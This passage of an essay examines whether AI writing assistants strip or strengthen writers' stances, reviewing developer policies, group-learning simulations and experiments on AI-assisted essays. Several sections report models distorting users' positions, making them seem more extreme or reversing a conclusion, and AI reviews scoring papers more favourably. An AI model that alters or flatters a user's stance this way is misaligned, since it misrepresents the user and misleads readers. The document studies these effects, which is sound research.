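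OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, reorganising the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent (OpenAI, 2026, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). In *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, Constantin (2026) reports that the model can now take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively, and that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully follow the guidance. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new version similar to the old one in practice and notes that users can still explicitly override the rules that OpenAI classes as user-level. In the 2025 version, these rules included both the objective default and the rule on advocacy.

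Editing falls between these cases, because someone who pastes in a draft and asks for more clarity wants neither the assistant's opinion nor a new piece of advocacy. In a passage of the revised text that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI notes that a user might later regret sending an angry email, and allows the model to point this out. But the model should not treat its prediction of what the user might decide as a decision the user has already made. By that standard, an assistant may tell a writer that the essay ignores the other side, but it should not quietly weaken the conclusion.

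The January 2026 version of *Claude's constitution*, which Anthropic describes as the final authority on its vision for its Claude models, compares Claude's position to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant. It says Claude should generally not volunteer opinions on heated political issues but should be willing to make the strongest case for positions it does not hold. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to this vision.

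Anthropic's more specific instructions are similar. According to Fortune (2025), the company told Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions and persuasive rhetoric, to use neutral terms, and to be able to pass the "Ideological Turing Test", which requires describing an opposing view so well that its holders would accept the description as their own. Passing this test would partly answer Mill's objection.

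Anthropic also tests for even-handedness by sending Claude pairs of requests from opposite political positions. *Anthropic Releases New Evaluation Showing Claude's Political Even-Handedness* describes a test with 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. The tasks included persuasive essays, so the test covers some of what Claude writes for users. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, when Claude itself graded the answers, it marked a pair down if one side got a noticeably more persuasive or clearer answer than the other.

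Even-handedness in this sense is judged by comparing two essays, one from each side. Two one-sided essays of equal quality could pass, and so could two equally bland ones, so an assistant that weakened everyone's argument to the same degree would look even-handed. Anthropic gives separate scores for mentioning opposing perspectives and for refusing requests, but a high score for opposing perspectives could itself reflect the softening that worries defenders of advocacy.

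OpenAI's testing raises a similar problem. According to *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, the company wants to stop its models from expressing political opinions as their own, covering contested topics one-sidedly, or amplifying users' emotional political language. Amplifying that language is a fault in conversation, but a user may want heated language in a draft speech, and a model that has learned to tone it down in conversation might also tone it down in the speech.

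OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office, applies two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, to the large language models that US federal agencies buy. It implements an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025). The Department of Energy (2026) has since told its procurement staff that agencies must enforce both principles when they buy such models.

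The federal wording covers a model's outputs in general, so it includes drafts as well as answers. But the exception allows a civil servant to ask for a one-sided brief. The memo does not regulate what private citizens write, though it could still affect their writing if a company trains one model for all its customers.

| Source | What the assistant says for itself | What it writes for a user |
|---|---|---|
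| OpenAI's Model Spec | Objective by default; since October 2026 it can take a side when asked | Argues for almost any side on request |
| Anthropic's constitution and tests | Generally volunteers no opinion on heated political issues | Makes a strong case for either side, with equal quality |
| OMB's memo | Neutral, in models that federal agencies buy | The same, except for judgements the user prompts |
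| Stray's proposal | An answer that equal shares of each side consider fair | Not covered |

None of these provisions calls for an assistant to weaken the stance of a user's own draft, and respect for the user's autonomy is a reason to leave that stance alone. If assistants neutralise human writing anyway, the more likely reason is that habits learned for their own answers carry over to editing, or that they tend towards cautious prose. The developers' reasons for balanced answers therefore cannot justify neutralised essays. Any defence of those essays has to rest on how well people reason with them.

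### What the view predicts about neutralised writing

On this view, good edits add the strongest opposing reasons and keep the writer's own, but not every neutral edit does this. Changing "not needed" to "not strictly necessary" weakens a verdict without telling readers anything about the other side. Deleting a writer's best reason makes the text less informative, however fair the result sounds.

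Such edits should help most where readers see only one text and cannot question its author, as with a leaflet or a letter to a council. They should help less in a committee whose members disagree and have time to argue, because they will hear the objections anyway. Most people support balanced briefings for like-minded groups, whose members otherwise tend to become more extreme through discussion.

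Researchers could test the exposure argument by giving each reader one essay, either the one-sided original or a version with the main opposing reasons added by an assistant. Readers would then answer a factual question the essay bears on and state the best argument on each side. If readers of the balanced version were no more accurate and no better at stating the case they disliked, adding balance to the text would have little value. The 1979 experiment suggests that this outcome is quite possible for people with strong opinions.

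The effect on writers needs its own test, because participants in the experiments on considering the opposite did the considering themselves. Researchers could have an assistant balance writers' essays, then ask the writers a day later for the best objection to their own position. If they did no better than people who had written without help, the assistant would have improved the essays without changing how their writers thought.

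The result most damaging to this view would come from an experiment in which group members vote without discussion. Some groups would read one-sided essays from both camps, and others would read balanced essays containing the same reasons. Balanced essays should have their greatest advantage here, because nobody can answer a bad argument. If the groups that read one-sided essays still decided better, one-sided writing would have some value even without discussion, and it would be hard to maintain that balance serves groups better.

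## The view that the range of arguments matters, not each writer's slant

Advocates may help a group only because they keep it considering different options. If so, anything else that preserved that variety would help just as much, even if no writer were one-sided.

Most of the support for this view comes from computer simulations of groups solving problems, not from studies of writing. Simulated groups tend to do best when their disagreement lasts long enough for them to test the options and then ends in agreement. Kevin Zollman, the philosopher who wrote about the ulcer case, called this transient diversity. In his 2010 paper, quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*, he warns against discarding theories too quickly, as the ulcer researchers did, and against disagreeing for so long that the group never settles on anything.

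### Eight ways to delay agreement

Smaldino, Moser and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, reviewed models from fields including philosophy, organisational research and evolutionary biology. They concluded that anything that keeps a group's solutions diverse for longer will improve the solution it eventually agrees on, but will also delay agreement. They describe eight mechanisms that prolong this diversity.

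| Mechanism | How it keeps options open |
|---|---|
| Different starting beliefs | Members begin with different solutions |
| Different search methods | Members look in different places |
| Sparse networks | News of a promising solution takes longer to reach everyone |
| Slow or intermittent contact | Members work alone between exchanges |
| Copying errors | Members who try to copy a solution end up with a variant of it |
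| Selective copying | Members copy a solution only when, say, several others already use it |
| Reluctance to switch | Members keep their own solution unless another is much better |
| Mild distrust of outsiders | Each subgroup holds on to its beliefs for longer |

Only reluctance to switch and distrust of outsiders involve favouring one's own side. In these models, slow mail could help a group for the same reason that stubborn members do.

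Zollman found that a group can gain from limiting the information its members receive or from giving them more extreme starting beliefs. Doing both leaves the group worse off than doing either alone, because the disagreement becomes too stable. A committee that seldom meets and has several stubborn members may therefore gain nothing from more slant in its documents.

Experiments with people give mixed support. Smaldino and colleagues describe a game in which players combine ingredients into potions, and successful potions become ingredients for better ones. No group whose players could all see one another's recipes got past the limits set by its early discoveries, whereas more than half of the partly connected groups did. But in a large study by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts, fully connected groups did best even on complex problems, apparently because people kept trying different things even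 though they could see what everyone else was doing. Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson still describe the research on communication networks as contradictory in *Copy or collaborate?* (2025).

A range of arguments also doesn't help a group if nobody voices them. In a 1985 experiment by Garold Stasser and William Titus, groups of students chose the best of several candidates, and different members knew different things about them. Most students discussed only what the others already knew, and the information that only some members had did not change which candidate won. A group can therefore discuss fewer arguments than its members know, even if no assistant has edited their writing.

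### A slot machine with two arms

Gabriel and O'Connor (2024) used a simulation in *Can Confirmation Bias Improve Group Learning?* to test whether confirmation bias could usefully prolong diversity. They explain a version of the simulation in more detail in a later chapter, *Confirmation Bias and Group Learning*.

The simulated individuals, which modellers call agents, face a slot machine with two arms. Arm B pays out on 50% of pulls and arm A on 49.9%, but the agents do not know this. They could represent doctors choosing between two drugs, one of which cures one more patient in every thousand. For each arm, an agent keeps a count of successes, α, and failures, β, and expects the arm to pay out at a rate of α/(α + β). The counts start at random values between 0 and 4, so early results can easily change an agent's preference. In each round:

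1. Every agent pulls the arm it expects to pay better 1,000 times.
2. The agents share their results.
3. Every agent adds its own results to its counts, and decides separately about each set of results it receives from others.

It is hard to tell which arm is better. In 1,000 pulls, B pays out 500 times on average and A 499 times, but chance typically moves each total by about 16 in either direction. If one agent tests A and another tests B, B comes out ahead only about 51% of the time. The agents would have to pull each arm about two million times for the expected gap to reach twice the usual random variation.

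A group fails when everybody switches to A because of bad luck with B. Nobody then pulls B, so nobody finds out that it is better. Bad luck with A does no comparable damage, because a group that underrates A still chooses B, the right arm.

Gabriel and O'Connor add bias at the third step. The agent calculates λ, the probability it would have given to exactly those results, and accepts them with probability λ^*t*, where *t* is the strength of the bias. If *t* is 0, the agent accepts everything. If λ is 0.1, the agent accepts the results with probability 0.56 when *t* is 0.25, 0.32 when *t* is 0.5, and 0.18 when *t* is 0.75.

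Actual acceptance rates in the model are mostly much lower. A test of 1,000 pulls has 1,001 possible totals, and for an agent who expects an arm to pay out half the time, even the most likely total has a probability of only about 0.025. The table applies the formula to an agent who is almost certain that an arm pays out half the time, and to one who considers every payout rate equally likely.

| Agent's belief about the arm | Successes reported | λ | Accepts at *t* = 0.25 | Accepts at *t* = 0.5 | Accepts at *t* = 0.75 |
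|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain that it pays 50% | 500 | 0.025 | 40% | 16% | 6% |
| Certain that it pays 50% | 470 | 0.004 | 25% | 6% | 2% |
| Certain that it pays 50% | 450 | 0.0002 | 11% | 1% | 0.1% |
| No opinion | Any number | 0.001 | 18% | 3% | 0.6% |

The rule Gabriel and O'Connor call confirmation bias is therefore partly a general reluctance to use other agents' data. At *t* = 0.5, an agent ignores 84% of the results that match its beliefs perfectly, and an agent with no opinion about an arm ignores 97% of the data it receives about that arm. The rule also makes agents reject surprisingly good news about the arm they prefer, which people with a myside bias don't usually do.

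Gabriel and O'Connor also tested a rule closer to myside bias. Whether an agent accepts results depends only on which arm they favour, and the probability of acceptance is the agent's confidence in that arm raised to the power *t*. With *t* at 0.5, an agent who is 80% confident in B accepts 89% of results that favour B and 45% of those that favour A.

### Accuracy and speed

Under both rules, groups agreed on the better arm more often as *t* rose. Gabriel and O'Connor give exact figures for the original rule with *t* = 0.25, in networks where any two agents had a 50% chance of being connected. They compare these with figures for a variant in which agents could also reject their own results.

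| Agents in the group | Correct agreement | Correct agreement if agents can also reject their own results |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75.7% | 81.9% |
| 6 | 87.5% | 90.8% |
| 9 | 95.2% | 97.0% |
| 12 | 97.1% | 98.8% |
| 15 | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| 25 | 99.7% | 100% |

Even ignoring their own evidence helped the agents agree on the right arm, mainly in small groups. Groups of 25 had almost no room to improve.

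Biased groups took longer to agree in the simulations for *Confirmation Bias and Group Learning*. All the unbiased groups agreed within 10,000 rounds. With *t* at 0.25 or 0.5, more than 99% had agreed after 20,000 rounds. With *t* at 0.75, more than 95%, but not all, had agreed after 30,000.

Bias has both effects because biased agents ignore many of the results that go against their preference. Suppose B, the better arm, has a run of bad luck. Unbiased agents who prefer B hear about it from one another and may all switch to A at once, whereas some biased agents keep testing B. From those agents' later results, the others gradually learn that B is better. But biased agents who prefer A are just as slow to accept those results, and they use the worse arm in the meantime. A group that needs a decent answer soon may therefore do better without the bias.

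Bergerot, Barfuss and Romanczuk, in *Moderate confirmation bias enhances collective decision-making*, also found a benefit with a different learning rule. Their agents see what others choose and what they earn, and give more weight to whatever confirms their beliefs. The benefit therefore does not depend entirely on the unusual formula in Gabriel and O'Connor's model, although agents choose between two arms in both models.

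### When the disagreement never ends

Moderately biased agents are slow to accept unwelcome results, but there is always some chance that they will. Suppose an agent who prefers A has a 1% chance of accepting a set of results about B, and receives one set each round. After 300 rounds, the chance that it has accepted at least one set is 95% (1 − 0.99^300). Each set it accepts moves its estimate of B closer to the truth and makes the next set less surprising. If the agents exchange results for long enough, they always end up agreeing.

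Gabriel and O'Connor then changed the rule so that agents discarded any results whose probability fell below a fixed threshold. An agent who had come to think badly of B could now reject every good result about it. The agent also pulled only A, so it gathered no evidence about B of its own. Some groups split permanently into camps for A and B, and the stricter the threshold, the more often this happened. With strict thresholds, fewer agents ended up with true beliefs.

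The two kinds of bias may be hard to tell apart in practice. Gabriel and O'Connor point out that groups with moderate bias would also have looked polarised if they had stopped their simulations at an arbitrary moment. A committee that must decide next month does not benefit from a disagreement that would take two years to resolve.

### Only when the problem is hard

Gabriel and O'Connor's result resembles an earlier one of Zollman's. In 2007 he compared groups of three to ten unbiased agents using a similar slot machine. In some groups every agent saw everyone's results, and in others the agents formed a ring and each saw only their two neighbours' results. The fully connected groups agreed faster, but the rings agreed on the better arm more often because a run of bad luck reached fewer agents at once.

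*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated Zollman's simulations with a wider range of settings. In Zollman's version, the better arm paid out 50.1% of the time and the other 50%. With ten agents, the ring's advantage was below 2 percentage points when the better arm paid out 51% of the time, and it had vanished at 52.5%. At 52.5%, 1,000 pulls yield 25 extra successes on average, which is more than chance usually produces.

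Larger groups also needed the ring less. With 100 agents and Zollman's original payout rates, the fully connected groups were right 99.12% of the time and took 20 rounds on average, while the rings were always right but took 1,977. Few organisations would accept a hundredfold delay to avoid an error that happens in less than 1% of decisions.

Confirmation bias has similar limits in Gabriel and O'Connor's model. When they lowered arm A's payout rate from 49.9% to 47.5%, nearly every group found the better arm without any bias. When they made the problem harder by reducing each test to ten pulls, bias still helped, but less than they had expected. Ten pulls have only eleven possible totals, so each total is more probable and the agents reject less data. With ten pulls and *t* = 0.5, an agent who expects five successes accepts that result about half the time, compared with 16% for the most likely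 total in 1,000 pulls. In this model, the benefit of bias depends heavily on how much of one another's data the agents ignore.

Modellers could therefore test whether slant matters by comparing the biased agents with agents who discard the same share of other people's results at random. If both groups did equally well, the benefit would come from slower communication, and bias would be just one way to slow it.

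Curiosity may be another substitute. Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman built a model in which agents sometimes try the option they think is worse. When the agents did this often enough, fully connected groups did better than rings, because the agents kept testing both options. Rosenstock and colleagues found that this advantage also shrank as the problem became easier. They conclude that such models can suggest what might happen in real communities, but nobody knows how many of those communities face problems in the narrow range where the effect appears.

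### Honest reporters and stubborn readers

The agents in Gabriel and O'Connor's model report everything they find, so the model isn't direct evidence in favor of one-sided writing. An agent who prefers B still shares bad results for B in full. Agents are biased only when they judge what others have sent them. Mercier and Sperber expect the reverse, that people are biased when they produce arguments and fairly objective when they evaluate them, so the model wouldn't support their theory even if it described real groups perfectly.

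The agents do resemble advocates in that they collect evidence only about the arm they prefer, so the group learns about both arms only if its members disagree. This is a little like Ella studying suspension bridges while Dick studies cantilevers. But Ella would look for the advantages of her design, whereas the agents try to find out how good their arm is.

The model also contains no arguments. Its agents have only counts as evidence, and they cannot explain why a result is misleading, answer an objection or think of a new consideration. The benefit in the model comes from longer testing, whereas Mercier and Sperber's engineers benefit from criticism.

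*An Agent-Based Model of MySide Bias in Scientific Debates*, a simulation by Dupuis de Tarlé, Michelini and colleagues (2024), comes closer to an exchange of opinion essays. Its scientists have a myside bias both when they look for arguments and when they judge them, and this can lead the whole community away from the truth. A shared standard for filtering out weak arguments and equal numbers on each side at the start reduce the damage. Mercier and Sperber set similar conditions for useful disagreement, but in this model the conditions limit the harm that the bias does.

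A further difficulty is that opinion essays rarely concern problems of the kind that the models represent. Smaldino and colleagues list four assumptions that the models share:

- The problem is well defined, so that people can compare solutions directly.
- It is too complex for one person to solve easily.
- The members agree on which solutions are better.
- They want the same thing.

A town choosing between a library and a swimming pool probably meets none of these, except perhaps the last. Repeated trials could not show that the library succeeds 50% of the time and the pool 49.9%. The models are at most an analogy for such questions, in that a group may settle too early on the answer its members happened to hear first.

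### Language models and the variety of thought

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) argue in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* that people who write and think with the same few language models will become more alike in their language, perspectives and ways of reasoning. They illustrate differences in reasoning with Menominee children, who are Native American and often group animals by shared habitat, and European-American children, who tend to group them by biological category.

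If only the range of arguments matters, changes in language are less worrying than changes in perspective or reasoning. Sourati and colleagues cite research in which polishing texts with a language model made it harder to predict the writers' politics, personality, gender or age. This would matter to the council if it wanted to know who was writing, but it could still read about the ambulances. Changes in perspective and reasoning are more serious because they affect which considerations people notice. Sourati and colleagues report that people who used ChatGPT to generate ideas produced more detailed ones that were also more alike, though this does not necessarily mean that a group will make fewer arguments.

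They also argue that language models tend to reproduce the views of Western, liberal, well-paid and highly educated men and present those views as the norm, rather than drawing everyone towards a neutral middle. A neutral-sounding edit could therefore replace a resident's unusual reason with one that seems obvious to someone from a very different background.

Sourati and colleagues accept that people who think very differently find it harder to communicate and coordinate. But they overstate the evidence for the benefits of diversity when they write that groups whose members reason differently consistently outperform groups of the most able individuals. They cite a paper by Lu Hong and Scott Page, which reports a mathematical model. The more recent *Tolerance to failure unleashes the benefits of cognitive diversity* describes a simulation in which differences in learning strategy did not produce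 the expected benefit on their own, and suggests that earlier results may have come from moderate non-conformity instead. A group may need members who stick with an unpopular idea for a while, as well as members who think differently.

Uniform writing could also do harm through repetition. People tend to find a statement more believable after encountering it several times, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. According to *Three People Make a Tiger*, a study using network models, this effect makes a group less likely to reach true beliefs. If assistants added the same point about lost trade to 200 letters, a councillor might give it more weight than a single repeated reason deserves.

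### Mentioning an option and working on it

The best objection to this view is that an option can remain in the literature after everyone has stopped pursuing it. In Gabriel and O'Connor's model, the group learns about option B only while somebody tries it, so a note saying that B exists would not help. Doctors in the 1960s could have read about the bacterial theory of ulcers in a balanced review article, but someone still had to repeat the biopsies with a better stain. A neutral essay that lists every option may give nobody a reason to do that work.

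A similar problem appears in groups of AI models. *When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?* (2026) describes experiments that introduced temporary dissent into such groups. With GPT-4o mini, an older model, this helped, as the theory of transient diversity predicts. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it helped only when the models also revised their conclusions, and different wording or even a different stated opinion was not enough.

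People who think only the range of arguments matters can reply that somebody could divide up the research without encouraging bias. Gabriel and O'Connor discuss a proposal by Jingyi Wu and O'Connor that central funding bodies should spread research across several approaches. Scientists could then judge all the evidence rationally without the group abandoning an approach too early. Gabriel and O'Connor add that this may be impossible outside science, where often no one has the power to assign the work. No one can tell residents which side of the high street question to investigate, so they may investigate a side only because they already favour it.

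An experiment could separate the effects of slant and range by giving each group one of four sets of letters about the high street. Two sets would contain all ten reasons from the invented example, one written by advocates on both sides and the other in neutral prose. The other two would contain only the four obvious reasons, again in one-sided and neutral versions. If only range matters, the groups given ten reasons should make better decisions than those given four, and slant should make no difference.

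Even that result would not show whether advocates search harder for reasons, as they do in the invented example. To test this, the researchers would also have to ask people to write their own letters, some as advocates and some as neutral advisers, and give everyone the same amount of time. If the advocates together found more distinct reasons than the neutral advisers, slant would still matter because it widens the range of arguments.

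## Do AI writing assistants remove a writer's stance?

Two research teams published conflicting answers in 2026. Abdulhai and colleagues found that people who relied heavily on a chatbot wrote more neutral essays, while Röttger and colleagues found that AI made writers seem more extreme and more confident. Assistants probably have both effects, depending mainly on whether the writer tells them what to argue. On some topics they also shift texts towards one side, which may matter more to a group than either effect.

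### Neutral essays about money

In the experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, 45 people wrote an essay about money and happiness without AI, and another 55 could use GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, however they liked. Twelve of the 55 refused to let it generate any of their essay. The researchers counted 28 people, including those twelve, as light users because they estimated that the chatbot wrote less than 40% of their text, and the transcripts were consistent with that. The neutrality result concerns the other 27, the heavy users.

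The reported rise of 68.9% is relative, so it could mean an increase from 20% of essays to 34%, or from 50% to 84%. The paper shows the shares in a chart, but the statistical test it reports also allows a rough estimate. If the test compared the proportion of neutral essays in the two groups, its result (*t* = 2.44, with 69 degrees of freedom) fits a 68.9% rise only if about 42% of the control group's essays and 71% of the heavy users' essays were neutral. That would be roughly 19 of 45 essays and 19 of 27, which means many people were neutral about money without any help.

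The main weakness is that participants chose how much to use the chatbot. People with no firm opinion may have been more willing to let it write for them, and their essays might have been neutral anyway. The researchers assigned people at random only to the groups of 45 and 55. If the light users wrote neutral essays as often as the control group did, about 56% of all essays in the AI group would be neutral, compared with 42% in the control group. With so few people, this gap could easily be due to chance.

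Light and heavy use were also hard to tell apart. The participant whose draft changed from "not needed" to "not strictly necessary" counted as a light user, although several sentences in the finished essay came almost word for word from the chatbot's suggestions.

The statistics are also in some doubt, because Abdulhai and colleagues give the p-value as 0.017 under the chart and as below 0.036 in the main text, without explaining why the two figures differ. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if AI had no effect, and both figures are below the usual threshold of 0.05. The abstract of a workshop version with 50 users, *How LLMs Distort & Transform Our Language*, reports a loss of creativity and personal voice but does not mention neutrality.

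GPT-4o labelled each essay as for, against or neutral, but those labels don't fit the question well. Two of the heavy users' essays that Abdulhai and colleagues describe as neutral report a 2010 finding by Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton that happiness rises with income up to about $75,000 a year and then levels off. "Yes, up to a point" is a definite answer that someone could dispute, but it is neither a plain yes nor a plain no.

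In the transcripts of these two essays, one writer requested an introduction arguing that people need some money for basic needs but that money alone cannot make them truly happy, and the chatbot wrote that argument. The other writer asked the chatbot whether money leads to happiness, then requested an objective opening, a more subjective paragraph and a conclusion, without ever stating an opinion. The chatbot did not remove a stance that either writer had given it. Two transcripts cannot show how common this was, but they do show that a neutral essay does not prove the writer's opinion was lost.

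### Edited essays about self-driving cars

Abdulhai and colleagues also studied what happens when a model edits a finished draft. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students wrote essays for or against self-driving cars, then revised them after receiving an expert's comments. The researchers asked GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku to revise the same first drafts, and compared the results with the students' own revisions.

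The researchers measured changes in meaning by converting each essay into a list of numbers called an embedding, which places texts with similar content close together. The students' revisions moved their essays a short way in various directions. The models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction, which the researchers describe as toward support for self-driving cars.

But the researchers illustrate this change of stance with examples and do not count how many essays changed sides, and the examples don't all point the same way:

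- GPT-5 mini edited a paragraph that listed arguments on both sides before preferring self-driving cars. It kept the benefits, reduced the objections to a remark about imperfect technology, and made the verdict firmer.
- Claude Haiku, asked to correct grammar, edited a conclusion that America was perhaps not ready because the perks did not outweigh the cons. It deleted "perhaps" and wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which is a reason for the opposite conclusion.
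- Gemini 2.5 Flash expanded an enthusiastic introduction and added that the cars' widespread use had "a complex dual potential".

The prompts also allowed larger changes than the task names suggest. The instruction for "minimal" edits was to rewrite the essay at a similar length. One version of the grammar-edit prompt included the expert's comments, which covered claims and evidence as well as wording. On one measure, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini moved the essays about three times as far with those comments as without them. Someone who only wants the grammar corrected may therefore get a text much closer to the original than the main results imply.

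Peer reviews also show a shift towards approval. Abdulhai and colleagues compared scores for papers submitted to a 2026 machine learning conference that had each received one review written by a person and one written by AI. The average score was 4.13 in the human reviews and 4.43 in the AI reviews. A reviewer who has AI write the whole review may score a paper slightly higher than they would have alone.

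### Political opinions that seem firmer

Röttger and colleagues compared two texts by the same person, so the comparison isn't skewed by who chooses to use AI. In their main study, 1,501 UK adults each responded to three political propositions from a set of 100, with equal numbers favouring the left and the right. One proposition was that the UK should make COVID-19 vaccination compulsory for everyone eligible. The writers rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words.

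ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 or DeepSeek V3 then wrote another paragraph based on the rating, the list of reasons or the writer's own paragraph. The researchers asked writers to edit the AI paragraph until it reflected their opinion. Writers changed 23% of the AI paragraphs, and most of the changes were small. In 63% of cases they preferred the AI paragraph to their own, and in about half of those cases they said it expressed their opinion better.

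About ten readers rated each paragraph, without knowing that AI might be involved. On scales of 0 to 100, AI made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme, 7.8 points more confident and 0.8 points less open to changing their minds. It also made them seem friendlier, more optimistic and less angry, so an assistant can soften the tone of a text while making its position seem firmer.

These averages leave out the 16% of cases in which writers preferred their own paragraph, because those writers would probably not have used the AI version. Including these cases did not change the overall results. All three AI models had broadly similar effects.

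AI also made writers seem more equally confident. It raised the perceived confidence of writers who had seemed unsure (the 10th percentile) by 18.3 points, but of those who had seemed very sure (the 90th percentile) by only 2.6. The spread of the confidence ratings, measured by standard deviation, fell from 24.1 to 20.5.

This could harm a group even if everyone's stance stayed the same. A committee member who writes "I'm not sure about this, but..." tells colleagues how much weight to give the point. If an assistant makes every member sound sure, colleagues lose that information. Röttger and colleagues also asked writers some of the same questions about themselves, and found that AI assistance made readers' impressions of them less accurate.

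### Why writers keep text they object to

Most writers did not want AI to make their politics seem more extreme. The writers' average agreement that this would be acceptable was 35 on a scale from 0 to 100. They may not have known it was happening, so Röttger and colleagues ran a second study with 669 new writers and showed some of them a warning.

Some writers read a warning that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme, others read that it tends to make writing clearer, and others read both. The warning appeared before they edited the AI paragraph and again before they chose between the two versions. No warning reliably changed how often writers edited the AI text or preferred it. General advice to check AI output therefore seems unlikely to protect a writer's stance.

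In a third study, with 769 writers and 2,543 readers, the researchers tried to change the AI text itself. The models worked from the writers' lists of reasons, the condition with the strongest polarising effect in the main study. Without correction, AI made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme. A 113-word instruction not to distort the writer's position lowered this to 6.2 points, but the reduction could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08).

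A more elaborate method worked better. The researchers used the ratings from the main study to train two models that predict readers' impressions:

1. One model read the writer's list of reasons and predicted how strongly a paragraph in the writer's own words would come across.
2. The AI assistant wrote ten versions of the paragraph.
3. The other model predicted how strongly each version would come across.
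4. The system chose the version closest to the writer's predicted position, with a larger penalty for versions that seemed too extreme than for those that seemed too moderate.

This method, called reranking, reduced the polarising effect by 54.6%, to 3.4 points. But writers then preferred the AI text in only 48.8% of cases, compared with 58.9% without reranking. Reranking also removed about a quarter of the gains in clarity and confidence. Readers who thought a writer was more extreme also tended to think the writer was more confident (a correlation of 0.60) and clearer (0.52), so it was hard to change one impression without changing the others. A company that made its assistant more faithful in this way might lose users.

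Two further studies tested whether AI assistance affected readers' behaviour and opinions. In one, 802 readers received 20p for each paragraph they read and could give some of it to the author. The researchers told them that the author would receive triple the amount given and could return some, but the researchers set the returns themselves. Readers gave 1.56p more when the paragraph was AI-assisted. In the other, 7,996 readers rated their agreement with a proposition before and after reading a paragraph about it. Their ratings moved 1.41 points further towards the paragraph's position when it was AI-assisted than when it was human-written.

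Both effects were larger for paragraphs where AI had changed readers' impressions most. For those paragraphs, AI's advantage was 2.49 points in trust and 2.87 points in persuasion. Where AI had changed impressions least, its advantage was 0.58 points in trust, with no detectable advantage in persuasion.

Röttger and colleagues selected these paragraphs by the average change across 20 ratings, including clarity and informativeness, so we can't conclude that extremity is what persuades people. AI had also changed impressions most where the person's own writing was weak, so part of the advantage may come from comparing good prose with poor prose. For a group, though, the cause matters less than the result, which is that members who use AI may win more support without having better reasons.

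### Fewer words like "perhaps" and "clearly"

Linguists study stance by counting stance markers, the words and phrases that show how a writer relates to a claim, such as "perhaps", "clearly", "unfortunately" and "I think". Jiang and Hyland (2026), in *Taking a stance*, compared argumentative essays by British undergraduates with essays by ChatGPT on the same topics. ChatGPT used significantly fewer stance markers and a narrower range of them, and its essays conveyed a much weaker sense of an author.

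A text without stance markers can still take a side. "Closing the high street would harm local shops" has none, but it makes a stronger claim than "I think closing the high street would probably harm local shops", which has two. Abdulhai and colleagues found about half as many pronouns in heavy AI users' essays as in the control group's. This may support the finding that AI makes writing neutral, but it doesn't establish that the essays took no side.

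The effect of removing a stance marker depends on the marker. Deleting "clearly" weakens a claim, while deleting "perhaps" strengthens it. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026), a paper on AI edits to research writing, gives the example of an editor that changes "roughly 1.5 percent water" to "exactly 1.5 percent". If assistants delete many expressions of doubt along with the first person, a linguist could correctly find their texts less personal, and an ordinary reader could correctly find them more confident.

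Another limit of Jiang and Hyland's comparison is that the ChatGPT essays were not based on any person's opinion, so there was no stance for ChatGPT to remove. Researchers at the University of Warwick examined 4,820 student reports from a ten-year period and found that the writing had become more formal and more positive since 2022. But they did not assess which students had used AI, and a change in tone does not show a change in stance, because a report can be positive in tone while arguing against something.

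### Why the two studies disagree

The two experiments differ in so many ways that no single difference is certain to explain the conflict.

| | Abdulhai and colleagues | Röttger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does money lead to happiness? | 100 UK political propositions |
| Comparison | Different people with and without AI | Two texts by the same person |
| What the assistant received | Whatever the participant typed | The writer's rating, reasons or paragraph |
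| How the researchers assessed stance | GPT-4o labelled each essay for, against or neutral | About ten readers rated each text on a scale |
| Result | More neutral essays | Writers seemed more extreme |

The most likely explanation is that the assistant knew the writer's view in one experiment and often may not have known it in the other. Röttger and colleagues always gave the assistant some information about the writer's position, even if it was only a number. In the experiment on money, people could ask for an essay without giving an opinion, as one transcript shows. OpenAI's rules for its models would lead to the same difference, because they favour an objective answer to a question but a persuasive text when the user requests one.

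In *Stance Drift*, Liu and Bien (2026) add some evidence that language models do not always default to neutrality. They gave a model a position on a five-point scale, asked it to argue from that position, and had another model infer the position from the argument. The inferred position often differed from the assigned one. Most errors made the position more extreme, turned a neutral position into a partisan one, or switched sides. A model told to be neutral therefore does not reliably produce a neutral text.

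In the same work, Liu and Bien compared the models' readings with people's on a single proposition, and the results suggested that some of the errors came from the model that read the argument. GPT-4o may have made similar errors when it labelled the essays in the experiment on money.

The results of Röttger and colleagues count against another explanation, that assistants neutralise what they draft from scratch but preserve the stance of what they rewrite. The polarising effect was strongest when the assistant drafted from a list of the writer's reasons, so drafting does not make a text neutral if the assistant knows which side to take. Giving the assistant a full draft did roughly halve the distortion. Averaged over 20 scales, readers' impressions changed by 10.5 points when the assistant had only the writer's rating and 10.2 when it had the reasons, but by 6.0 when it improved a full paragraph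 and 4.8 when it rewrote one.

The question probably matters too. "Does money lead to happiness?" has an obvious middle answer, which by the estimate above about two in five people gave without help. With a proposition about compulsory vaccination, writers are asked to support or oppose a policy. Nobody has yet given both kinds of question to the same writers and the same assistant.

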